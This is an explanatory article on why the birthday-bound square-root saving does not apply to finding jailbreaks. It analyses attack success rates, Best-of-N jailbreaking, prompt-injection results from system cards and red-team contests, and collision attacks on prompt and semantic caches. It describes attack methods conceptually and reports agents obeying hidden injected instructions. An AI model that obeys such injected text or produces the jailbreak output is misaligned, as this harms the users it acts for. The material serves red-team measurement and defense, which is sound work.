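# Birthday bounds and the number of red-team attempts needed to find a jailbreak

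## What is a birthday bound, and what counts as a red-team attempt?

A birthday bound estimates how many random draws it takes before some value turns up twice. With N equally likely values, the answer is roughly the square root of N, which is far fewer than most people would guess. Cryptographers use it to decide how long a hash function's output has to be. Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. For a language model, this mostly means trying to get harmful output that the developer trained it to refuse. Someone who has failed a thousand times will want to know how many more tries a success would take. Both problems involve repeated random tries at something unlikely, but whether the square-root estimate applies to red teaming depends on what the red team is looking for and what it counts as one try.

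### The birthday problem

A room must hold at least 23 people before it is more likely than not that two of them share a birthday. This assumes that each birthday is equally likely to fall on any of 365 days, regardless of the other birthdays, so it ignores leap years, twins and seasonal patterns in births.

The easy way to get this result is to calculate the chance that nobody matches. If the people come in one by one, the second avoids the first one's birthday with probability 364/365, the third avoids both earlier birthdays with probability 363/365, and so on down to 343/365 for the twenty-third. The product of these fractions is 0.493, so the probability of at least one match is 0.507.

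The same argument works for q draws from N equally likely values. If the first i draws were all different, the next one avoids them with probability 1 − i/N, so

P(no repeat) = (1 − 1/N) × (1 − 2/N) × … × (1 − (q − 1)/N).

For small x, 1 − x is very close to e^(−x). Put that in place of every factor and the exponents add up to −(1 + 2 + … + (q − 1))/N, which is −q(q − 1)/(2N). Hence

P(repeat) ≈ 1 − exp(−q(q − 1)/(2N)).

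With q = 23 and N = 365 the exponent is −253/365, or −0.693, and the formula gives 0.500 where the exact figure is 0.507. To find where even odds come in general, set the probability to one half. That gives q(q − 1) = 2N ln 2. For large q the left side is nearly q², so q ≈ √(2 ln 2) × √N, or about 1.18√N. For 365 days this comes to 22.5. (The average wait for the first repeat is slightly longer, about 1.25√N, and if some values are likelier than others, repeats tend to come sooner.)

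The square root comes from counting pairs. A room of q people contains q(q − 1)/2 pairs, so 23 people make 253 pairs, each with a 1 in 365 chance of sharing a birthday. If the date is fixed in advance, say 16 September, each person provides only one chance of a match, again 1 in 365. A room of 23 then has a 6.1% chance of containing someone born on that date, and even odds take 253 people. The number is 253 in both cases because even odds need about that many chances of 1 in 365, and 23 people are enough to provide them when any pair can match.

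### Collisions and preimages

A hash function turns an input of any length, such as a password or a contract, into an output of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output. An n-bit output has 2^n possible values, and a well-designed function spreads its inputs over them as if at random, with each value equally likely.

Two different inputs with the same output are a collision. Collisions must exist because there are more possible inputs than outputs, so the function's security depends on how hard they are to find. A preimage is an input that produces a particular output chosen in advance.

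The brute-force way to find a collision is to hash different inputs and store the outputs until one repeats. This is the birthday problem with N = 2^n possible outputs, so the chance of a collision reaches 50% after about 1.18 × 2^(n/2) evaluations. Finding a preimage, an input that hashes to a given output, is like looking for somebody born on 16 September. Each evaluation has a 2^(−n) chance of producing that output, and storing earlier outputs doesn't help. The search takes about 2^n evaluations on average, or 0.69 × 2^n for a 50% chance of success.

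| Output length | Evaluations for even odds of a collision | Evaluations for even odds of a preimage |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 77,000 | 3.0 billion |
| 64 bits | 5.1 billion | 1.3 × 10^19 |
| 128 bits | 2.2 × 10^19 | 2.4 × 10^38 |
| 256 bits | 4.0 × 10^38 | 8.0 × 10^76 |

The gap matters for digital signatures because signature schemes usually sign a document's hash rather than the document itself. An attacker who finds a harmless contract and a fraudulent one with the same hash can get the first signed and attach the signature to the second. To prevent this, designers need a hash about twice as long as they would need to resist preimage attacks alone.

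A collision search is a search for any two inputs that share an output. A target search is a search for an input that produces any one of a set of outputs chosen in advance. A preimage search is a target search with only one output in the set.

### How a language model produces a completion

A hash function gives one output per input, but a language model can normally give many, because its text is drawn at random one token at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the process. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. The finished text is called a completion. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about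 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of 20 tokens, more than the number of outputs of a 256-bit hash function, though the sequences are far from equally likely.

Temperature, written T, controls how random the draw is. If z is a token's score, its probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal use a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. As T rises from 0.5 to 1 to 2, the top token's probability falls from 0.869 to 0.637 to 0.453, and the bottom token's rises from 0.001 to 0.019 to 0.079. A higher temperature can therefore make an unlikely token many times more likely without changing the model's scores. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software usually treats that setting as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time. The same prompt then gives the same completion, apart from small numerical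 differences between runs on a provider's servers.

Temperature alone never reduces a token's probability to zero, as Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, but truncation does. A common form, top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to some threshold, such as 0.95. Under truncation, a given prompt cannot produce some completions at all, however often anyone sends it. Outsiders often have little control over these settings. Aboulalaâ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set a default temperature of 1.0 for developers, and that several frontier models now reject any other sampling settings.

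### Request, prompt, completion, judge

Red teaming began mainly as a way to collect examples of what can go wrong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe how people increasingly use it to produce numbers. We need to know the units to interpret those numbers.

Start with the request, which is the harmful thing asked for, whatever the wording. A prompt is the exact input sent to the model, so one request can go into a great many prompts. A completion is one response that the model samples for one prompt. A judge, which may be a person or another program, decides whether the completion counts as harmful. One prompt, one completion and one verdict make an attempt. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model an attack in the same way, as a chain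 of attacker, model and judge that ends in a 0 or a 1. A jailbreak is an attempt that gets the model to produce output it was trained or set up to refuse. (Many papers use the word for the prompt alone.)

A request differs from a prompt, since attempts at the same request can use many prompts or repeat a single one. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Every attempt used a freshly altered prompt, for instance one with random capital letters, and got one completion. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) also made 10,000 attempts per request, on 313 requests from another collection, StrongREJECT, but they sampled all 10,000 completions from the same prompt at temperature 1.

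Both teams could say that they tried each request 10,000 times, but Hughes and colleagues varied the prompt as well as sampling the model's random answers, while Angell and colleagues only sampled answers to an unchanged prompt. A red team could also reach 10,000 attempts by sampling 100 completions for each of 100 prompts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) therefore treats the number of prompts and the number of completions per prompt as separate quantities.

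Judges differ at least as much as prompts do. Angell and colleagues used a classifier that gives each completion one of five scores between 0 and 1, and counted 0.75 or more as harmful. Hughes and colleagues had a language model flag completions, then reviewed every flagged one by hand and counted even partial information as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much the choice of judge can affect results. It tested 50 unaltered requests, with 100 completions for each. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% under a judge that only looked for listed refusal phrases, and 80% and 50% under two others. Some of the completions were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the true criterion, which is what an expert applying the written policy would decide, from the judge, which often approximates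 it poorly.

### Success probability and ASR@N

The success probability, p, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It depends on the model, the request, the way the red team writes its prompts, the sampling settings and the judge. If the prompt stays fixed, as in Angell and colleagues' experiment, p is the chance that one completion of that prompt counts as harmful. If the prompt varies, p is that chance averaged over the prompts the red team might have written.

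The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. (N here is the number of attempts, whereas in the birthday formula it was the number of possible values.) Chouldechova and colleagues warn that the name is easy to misread, because the rate is a share of requests, not of attacks. When Hughes and colleagues report 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, after 10,000 attempts per request, they mean that at least one attempt succeeded for about 124 of their 159 requests, though the share of all attempts that succeeded may be tiny.

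An attack success rate (ASR) is close to meaningless without the number of attempts, N. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one jailbreaking method scored 89% and another scored 31% on the same model. The first method sampled 392 completions for every request and kept the best, while the second sampled only one. A request with a success probability of p = 0.01 per attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts.

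The arithmetic behind that 98% is the simplest way of counting attempts. If each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

For small p, it takes about 0.69/p attempts to reach a 50% chance of at least one success, and an average of 1/p attempts to get the first success. If p is one in a thousand, that is 693 attempts for a 50% chance and 1,000 on average. The formula gives the chance of success when p is known. Estimating p from an observed success rate is harder, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* cautions that a best-of-100 rate does not by itself give the probability for a single completion.

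The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another. At the very least, according to *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), the N draws have to be different attempts, and the difference can come only from randomness in how the prompts are written or in the model and its defences. Sending one fixed prompt a hundred times at temperature 0 is nearly the same as making a single attempt.

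p also has to be the same for every attempt. Feng and colleagues partly relax this by letting p differ between requests, while keeping it fixed for all attempts at the same request. Nobody can retrain the model, adjust its filters or block the red team's account between the first attempt and the last. And the judge has to be right. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless completion in a thousand, at random, would almost certainly report a success within 10,000 attempts, even against a model that never produced anything harmful.

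## Does the square-root saving apply to finding a jailbreak?

The square-root saving does not apply to an ordinary jailbreak search. The saving comes from comparing outputs with each other to find a collision, but whether an output is harmful depends on that output alone. Nobody seems to have proposed the birthday estimate for red teaming in print, so it is only an analogy. Its appeal is that it would reduce roughly a million attempts to roughly a thousand.

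The nearest thing to a published theory of the number of queries is Kaneko and Baldwin's *Bits Leaked per Query*. They use ε for the chance of failure that an attacker will tolerate, not the success probability of an attempt. By their account, the attacker needs roughly 1/ε queries if the replies reveal almost nothing about how to succeed, and a number proportional to log(1/ε) if each reply reveals a fixed amount. This saving comes from learning from the replies. Their argument never matches one reply against another, so it doesn't involve a square-root saving, although they describe the drop as "quadratic to logarithmic".

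### What sorting gets for free

After evaluating a hash function q times, the searcher sorts the outputs, which puts equal ones next to each other. This effectively checks all q(q − 1)/2 pairs without evaluating the function again. With a 32-bit hash, 77,000 evaluations produce about 3 billion pairs, which give roughly as many chances of success as a preimage search gets from 3 billion evaluations.

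Suppose a red team has stored 77,000 completions instead. These also form about 3 billion pairs, and the team could sort them too, but two identical refusals are still refusals. (Matches among successful attempts are useful for something else, namely estimating how many jailbreaks remain unfound.)

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a red team as a process D that produces inputs. The model M turns an input x into an output M(x), and a detector C returns 1 if that output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. Tail risk is the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x comes from D. If the model samples its answers, the random draws can count as part of x, and the tail risk is then the success probability p.

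C evaluates one output at a time, whereas a collision test compares two, so 77,000 completions give the red team only 77,000 verdicts. The policy and the judge also determine which outputs count as harmful before the search starts, so looking for a jailbreak is a target search.

### How many attempts a rare success takes

To turn the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, into a number of attempts, let d be the chance of finding nothing that the red team is willing to tolerate. Setting (1 − p)^N = d and taking logarithms gives N = ln d / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

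N ≈ ln(1/d)/p.

The numerator is 0.69 for a 50% chance of success, 3.00 for 95% and 4.61 for 99%. The last two columns of the table give the birthday figure, 1.18/√p, and the actual chance of success after that many attempts.

| p | Attempts for 50% | Attempts for 95% | Attempts for 99% | Birthday figure | Real chance at the birthday figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 69 | 300 | 460 | 12 | 11% |
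| 10^−3 | 693 | 3,000 | 4,610 | 37 | 3.6% |
| 10^−4 | 6,930 | 30,000 | 46,100 | 118 | 1.2% |
| 10^−5 | 69,300 | 300,000 | 461,000 | 372 | 0.37% |
| 10^−6 | 693,000 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 1,180 | 0.12% |
| 10^−7 | 6.9 million | 30 million | 46 million | 3,720 | 0.037% |
| 10^−8 | 69 million | 300 million | 461 million | 11,800 | 0.012% |

A 20-bit hash function has about a million possible outputs, and about 1,200 evaluations give even odds of a collision. If a red team makes 1,200 attempts to find a jailbreak, each with a one in a million chance of success (p = 10^−6), its overall chance of finding one is 0.12%. Even odds take about 693,000 attempts, and a 95% chance takes about 3 million.

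The birthday estimate of 1,180 attempts is too low because it treats every pair of attempts as a chance to find a jailbreak. Those attempts form about 695,000 pairs, which would be enough for even odds if each pair had its own one in a million chance of being a jailbreak. Only individual attempts count, so the estimate is too low by a factor of nearly 600. This factor is about 0.59/√p, so the error is about sixfold at p = 10^−2 and nearly six-thousandfold at p = 10^−8. The estimate is therefore worst for the rarest outputs, where people most need help because they can't simply wait for an example to turn up.

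A developer who trusted the birthday figure would be too reassured by 1,180 refusals in a row. It might think the test had a 50% chance of finding a jailbreak, but at p = 10^−6, all 1,180 attempts fail 99.88% of the time. Anthropic has described the same danger with a jailbreaking technique that looks useless after thousands of attempts in an evaluation but works after perhaps a million in real use. At p = 10^−6, 5,000 attempts find nothing 99.5% of the time, while a million attempts find a jailbreak 63% of the time.

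The chance of success also grows differently in the two kinds of search. While the chance is small, it is about Np in a target search, so doubling the attempts doubles it. In a collision search it grows with the number of pairs, so doubling the evaluations roughly quadruples it. If the birthday analogy held, measured success rates would climb faster than the simple formula predicts, but in published experiments they usually climb more slowly.

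### Does it help that many answers would do?

A preimage search has one target, but a harmful request has an enormous number of acceptable answers, because the same information can be worded in many ways. Cryptographers have studied searches with many targets and found that extra targets make the search easier.

*Mitigating Multi-Target Attacks in Hash-based Signatures* (Hülsing, Rijneveld and Song) considers an attacker who holds M outputs of an n-bit hash function and can break a system by finding an input that produces any of them. Each evaluation has an M/2^n chance of success instead of 1/2^n, so the search takes about 2^n/M evaluations. One of the signature schemes the paper discusses can expose about 2^66 targets. With a 256-bit hash, the attacker's work then falls from 2^256 to 2^190 evaluations, and the designers would need a 322-bit hash to bring it back to 2^256.

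That is a huge saving, but it comes from dividing by M, not from taking a square root. The number of attempts falls to 2^(n/2) only if M is about 2^(n/2), which for a 256-bit hash means 2^128 targets.

For a jailbreak, the success probability p already accounts for the many completions that would succeed. It is the chance that a completion falls anywhere in the harmful set. Completions are not equally likely, so p is the sum of the probabilities of all the completions in that set, not a simple count. Someone who starts from p = 10^−6 and then lowers the estimated number of attempts because many answers would do is counting those answers twice.

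Having many requests is different from having many acceptable answers to one request. In a close parallel, Hülsing and colleagues give each target its own hash function, so an evaluation aimed at one target is useless against the others. The chance of success per evaluation goes back to 1/2^n, no matter how many targets there are. A red team with 100 harmful requests is in much the same position, because a completion that answers one request will seldom answer another. If p is 10^−6 for each request and one success is enough, the team still needs about 693,000 attempts in total for even odds, however it divides them among the requests.

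A search that starts from one target can sometimes get a square-root saving. Bernstein (2015), in *Break a dozen secret keys, get a million more for free*, compares two attacks. In the first, an attacker guesses keys for AES-128, a standard cipher with 128-bit keys, and succeeds by breaking the key of any one of 2^40 users. This makes each guess 2^40 times as effective, but the attacker can't increase the number of users. In the second, the attacker wants one particular secret key in elliptic-curve cryptography. The attacker can make any number of disguised copies of the matching public key, and a match between any guess and any copy reveals the original secret.

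T copies and G guesses give T × G possible matches. The attacker controls both numbers, so doubling both quadruples the chance of a match. They could therefore break a 128-bit curve with about 2^64 copies and 2^64 guesses.

In Bernstein's figures for a batch of about a million keys, increasing the attacker's work from 2^60 to 2^70 operations raises the expected number of broken 80-bit cipher keys about a thousandfold, from 1 to 1,024. For 160-bit elliptic-curve keys, the same increase in work raises the expected number about a millionfold, from 2^−40 to 2^−20.

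To copy the elliptic-curve attack, a red team would have to create new acceptable outputs as easily as it makes attempts. It can't, because a new prompt gives it another draw but doesn't change the set of acceptable outputs. The team could add acceptable outputs by lowering its standards after repeated failures, but it would then be looking for something else, with a different p.

Quantum computers are an exception, at least in theory. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, can find a marked item in about 1/√p steps when a fraction p of the items are marked, or about 1,000 steps for p = 10^−6. Hülsing and colleagues prove that no quantum algorithm can do much better, because its chance of success after q queries is at most 8p(q + 1)² on a function that marks inputs at random. By this bound, a 50% chance of success at p = 10^−6 takes at least about 250 queries. The saving comes from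 quantum search, not from pairs of outputs. It requires the attacker to run both the model and the judge on the quantum computer, on a superposition of many prompts, so someone who can only exchange ordinary text with a company's server cannot use it.

### Prompts made of two parts

A better candidate for a birthday saving is a jailbreak that needs two compatible ingredients. *Mission Impossible* (2024) models a prompt as a query joined to a concept, where only some combinations fit together. Suppose a red team writes 1,000 first halves and 1,000 second halves, and each combination has a one in a million chance of working. The 2,000 pieces make a million combinations, so there is a 63% chance that at least one works. This looks very much like the birthday problem, because a couple of thousand items are enough to make a one in a million event likely.

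But the team still has to find out which combination works, and it can only do that by trying each one on the model. Joining pieces of text with a script saves some writing, which was only a small part of the work. The team still needs about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of finding a combination that works.

Sorting would help only if the team could compute a label for each half separately, and a combination worked exactly when its two labels were equal. The team could then sort both lists by label, find a match on its own computer and send the model a single prompt. With a million equally likely labels, about 833 halves in each list would give even odds of a match. The contract forgery described earlier has this structure, because the attacker can hash each version of each contract separately and look for a hash that appears in both lists. There is little reason to expect refusals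 to work this way, because a language model computes its answer from the whole prompt, and the effect of one half may depend on almost anything in the other.

A red team might instead test combinations on a similar model that it runs itself, and send only the promising ones to the target model. This can save many queries to the target, which matters if the provider charges for them or limits them. But the substitute model still has to process every combination, so the total computation doesn't fall to its square root, as it would with a birthday saving. A combination that works on the substitute may also fail on the target.

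Two-part prompts can also produce a square-root saving without any matching. Suppose each half is right with probability one in a thousand, independently of the other, and the team can tell from the replies when the first half is right even if the second is wrong. The team can then find a good first half in 1,000 attempts on average, keep it, and find a good second half in another 1,000, for a total of 2,000 attempts instead of a million. Kaneko and Baldwin study this kind of gain, which depends on informative replies. If the model gives the same refusal until both halves are right, the team again needs a million attempts on average.

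### Where collisions do occur

Some of the software around a language model does compare hashes. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, saves work when a new prompt begins the same way as an earlier one. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that the program cuts each prompt into blocks of tokens and gives each block a key, which is a hash of the block's tokens and the previous block's key. If the key is already in the cache, the server loads the stored computation and skips that part of the prompt. If two different beginnings had the same key, the server could answer one prompt using computations from the other.

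The birthday formula applies to accidental collisions. A cache with a million different blocks and 64-bit keys would have about a 2.7 × 10^−8 chance of containing any collision. vLLM has used SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function with 256-bit outputs, by default since version 0.11. It also offers a faster 128-bit function, xxHash, with a warning that collisions could leak private information between customers.

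At 128 bits, accidental collisions are not much of a worry. But the formula assumes that outputs behave as if random, and xxHash is not a cryptographic function, so an attacker may be able to construct a collision deliberately.

vLLM has had a problem of this sort before. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, the program used to rely on the hash function built into the Python programming language. From Python 3.12 onwards, the hash of one particular value became a predictable constant, which made deliberate collisions more feasible. Someone who knew which prompts other people were using could fill the cache with a prompt that collided with one of them. Version 0.7.2 of vLLM fixed the flaw. Even here, the attacker was aiming at prompts already in use, so the search was a target search.

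Semantic caches make collisions much more likely by design. A semantic cache turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question's meaning, and returns a stored answer if the new embedding is close enough to an old one. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes these embeddings as fuzzy hashes. A tiny change in the input should completely scramble the output of a cryptographic hash, but a reworded question should still find the same answer in a semantic cache.

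A looser standard for what counts as close gives more matches, but more of them will be wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a stored answer is correct for a share g of incoming questions and the cache returns it for a share h, at least 1 − g/h of those returns are wrong. For example, if the answer is correct for 2% of questions but the cache returns it for 5%, at least 60% of those returns are wrong.

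The deliberate attacks on these caches are called collision attacks, but they are also target searches. Zhang and colleagues' attacker picks a victim's question, then looks for a prompt with a different meaning that the cache will treat as the same. In their tests on hijacking responses, the attack produced a match 86% of the time. The rate is that high because the attacker optimises the prompt against an embedding model, and chance matches contribute little to it.

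*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack in the same way but adds a second condition, that the model must also give the attacker's chosen answer to the colliding prompt. The defence relies on the attacker having less control over the answer than over the prompt. Before the server returns a stored answer, it generates roughly the first 20 tokens of a fresh one and checks that they are similar to the start of the stored answer. This reduced attackers' successful matches to close to zero and kept more than 90% of legitimate matches.

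The birthday estimate applies to a semantic cache when nobody is attacking it. If any two unrelated questions have a one in a million chance of matching by mistake, and the mistakes don't cluster around a few common phrasings, there is an even chance of at least one mistaken match after about 1,180 unrelated questions. The same figure was wrong for jailbreaks, but it is correct here because one in a million is now the chance for each pair of questions. A mistaken match gives one person the answer to someone else's question, which is not a jailbreak.

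## Why do measured success rates rise more slowly than the simple formula predicts?

Measured success rates rise more slowly than the simple formula predicts mainly because some requests are far harder to jailbreak than others. The first few attempts jailbreak the easy requests, and those that remain may have a success probability a thousand times lower. The formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, uses a single p for all requests, so it fails for a mixed collection even if it is exactly right for each request.

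### Ten thousand attempts per request

The best-known of these curves comes from Hughes and colleagues, who randomly altered their prompts. When they put every request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, in its original wording, the model gave a harmful answer to one request in 159 (0.6%). With altered prompts, the success rate reached 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000.

If every request had the same p, a success rate of 41% at 100 attempts would mean p = 0.0053. The formula would then predict 78% after only 287 attempts and almost exactly 100% after 10,000. The real search took about 10,000 attempts to reach 78%, roughly 35 times as many as the formula predicts.

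On GPT-4o, at least one of the first 100 attempts succeeded for half the requests, and at least one of 10,000 succeeded for 89%. Across the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the requests that were eventually jailbroken took no more than 100 attempts, which is 1% of the 10,000-attempt budget. For the Gemini models, the share was 22% to 30%.

The stopping rule may have flattened some of these curves. The team stopped working on a request as soon as the automatic judge flagged an answer. If a human reviewer later rejected that answer, the request counted as a failure even though it had not used all 10,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues blame this for the plateaus they saw at large N on models such as Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

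The same problem can't have affected Angell and colleagues, because they always drew all 10,000 completions of each unaltered request. They compared the result with a single greedy (temperature 0) completion.

| Model | Requests broken by one greedy completion | Requests broken by 10,000 sampled completions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
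| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A greedy completion isn't a random draw, so its success rate can't be used as p in the formula. But the success rates rose slowly and steadily as the number of completions grew, whereas with a single p the success rate would go from 10% to 90% while N grew only 22-fold. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 completions per request, and less safe after that.

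Some of the measured successes could be errors by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 at random, those errors alone would make 63% of requests count as broken. Only 17.9% do for Olmo-3-7B, so the judge's rate of random false alarms on that model's answers must be below about one in 50,000. The judge could still be making mistakes that cluster on particular requests.

### Published results at several attempt counts

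Newer figures come mostly from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. These figures usually concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page that an AI agent will read while doing a task for someone else. The attempt succeeds if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. Each test scenario corresponds to a request, and each version of the hidden text to a prompt.

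Few developers publish enough data to plot how attack success grows with the number of attempts. VentureBeat compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic did. Gray Swan, a security company that runs public red-teaming competitions, did much of the testing behind Anthropic's figures.

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. From the one-attempt rate, the formula predicts 38.2% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99.2% for a hundred, which is far too high.

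VentureBeat gives February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be about 10^−17, rather than the observed 21.4%.

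Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 and its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 allow the same comparison for newer models. The table's 15-attempt rows give the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect prompt injections. The other rows give the share of scenarios with at least one success. All Claude figures are for models with extended thinking and without the extra safeguards against prompt injection.

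| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, benchmark | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Fable 5, benchmark | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, browser use | 31.5% | 10 | 97.7% | 62.8% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | 100.0% | 57.5% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67.5% | 32.5% |
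| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66.1% | 7.1% |

Every measured rate is below the prediction. For Fable 5.1, the gap could be due to rounding, because a published 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%. The gap also has to be small while hardly any scenario has produced a success, because the chance of success is then about Np whether or not the scenarios differ. The scenarios did differ, since the Fable 5.1 rate at 15 attempts was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools.

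The computer-use test of Opus 5 shows most clearly that measured success rates rise more slowly because p differs between scenarios. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all, and about 15 succeeded. If p had been the same in every scenario, those successes would have been spread across about nine of them. Instead, they were all in one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. None of the 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios did.

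The share of successful attempts and the share of broken scenarios can even move in opposite directions. In the coding test, when an extra safeguard was switched on for Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Chance could explain a change that small. Even so, neither measure can be worked out from the other alone.

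These tests are an imperfect check of the formula. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker was a program that had learned from earlier interactions, and two successes in the same scenario may be nearly identical. The rates also depend on which scenarios are included. When Gray Swan's benchmark grew from 28 scenarios to 37, with more attacks and a different setup for the models, the published 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8%.

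Competitions report more alarming results because they often count by model. Dziemian (2026) describes the contest behind Gray Swan's benchmark, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and broke all of them. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports an earlier contest in which about one in every 25 chats produced a policy violation and every agent eventually failed. A model counts as broken if any attack on it succeeds, so the scenario that is easiest to break decides the result. ASR@N counts each request separately, so at large N the hardest requests determine how close it gets to 100%.

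### Two kinds of request

The effect can be large. Suppose half the requests in a collection have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.0001. The average is 0.05005, for which the formula gives a success rate of 99.4% after 100 attempts.

After 100 attempts, the true success rate is about 50.5%, the average of nearly 100% for the easy requests and 1% for the hard ones. At 10,000 attempts, each hard request has a 63% chance of having broken, which brings the overall rate to 82%. Someone using the average p would expect to reach 95% after 58 attempts, but it actually takes about 23,000.

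The average p correctly predicts the total number of successes. With 100 attempts at each request, an easy request produces ten successes on average, but only the first raises ASR@N because the request is already broken after that.

Differences between requests can only make the success rate lower than the formula predicts. As p increases, (1 − p)^N falls steeply and then levels off, so its graph curves upwards. For any function with that shape, the average of its values is at least its value at the average. The average chance that all N attempts fail is therefore at least (1 − average p)^N. With two attempts, the shortfall is exactly the variance of p. In the example, the variance is 0.0025, or 0.25 percentage points, so the true ASR@2 is 9.51% rather than the predicted 9.76%.

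This holds as long as each request's p stays constant across independent attempts. A measured curve that rises faster than the formula predicts would need another explanation, such as an attacker who learns from failures.

### How exponentials add up to a power law

Hughes and colleagues found that their curves had a regular shape as well as being slow. They plotted −ln(ASR@N) against N with logarithmic scales on both axes and got nearly straight lines. A straight line on such a graph is a power law, which they wrote as

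−ln(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b).

When the success rate is close to 1, −ln(ASR@N) is nearly the same as the unbroken share, the proportion of requests for which every attempt so far has failed. The two published rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% and 78%, give b ≈ 0.28, so halving −ln(ASR@N) takes about twelve times as many attempts. The team found similar slopes for many models, and power laws for image and audio prompts too. But the curve for GPT-4o bent slightly downwards, which means the attack did a little better than a power law predicts.

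This is puzzling at first. For a single request, the chance of total failure, (1 − p)^N, shrinks by the same factor with every extra attempt. That is an exponential fall, and in the long run it is much faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how both can be true. (The title refers to an earlier paper on language models that get many tries at maths and coding problems, where the same power law had turned up.)

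After N attempts, the share of requests still unbroken is roughly the share whose per-attempt success probability p is below 1/N, because most requests with p well above 1/N have broken and most with p well below it have not. If that share shrinks slowly as N grows, the measured success rate rises slowly, even if each request's chance of remaining unbroken falls quickly once N passes 1/p.

To make this exact, let f(p) be the density of success probabilities, so that the area under f between two values is the share of requests between them. The unbroken share after N attempts is

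U(N) = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp.

For large N, only values of p close to zero contribute much, and there (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np). Now suppose that near zero the density is itself a power law, f(p) ≈ C × p^(b − 1), with b greater than zero. Substituting u = Np turns the integral into

U(N) ≈ C × N^(−b) × ∫ u^(b − 1) e^(−u) du = C × Γ(b) × N^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. So a power law in the density, with exponent b − 1, produces a power law in the unbroken share, with exponent −b.

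Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: if −ln(ASR@N) follows a power law at large N, the density of p near zero must follow one too. The shape of the curve can therefore be used to infer how the hardest requests are distributed. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's exponent of 0.28 held as p approached zero, about half of the requests with p below any small value would also have p below a tenth of that value.

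However, the unbroken share eventually falls exponentially if every request has a p of at least some positive minimum. Schaeffer and colleagues use this to explain why Llama 3 8B's success rate rose faster than a power law. Every request broke within the budget, so there was no long tail of very hard ones to slow the curve.

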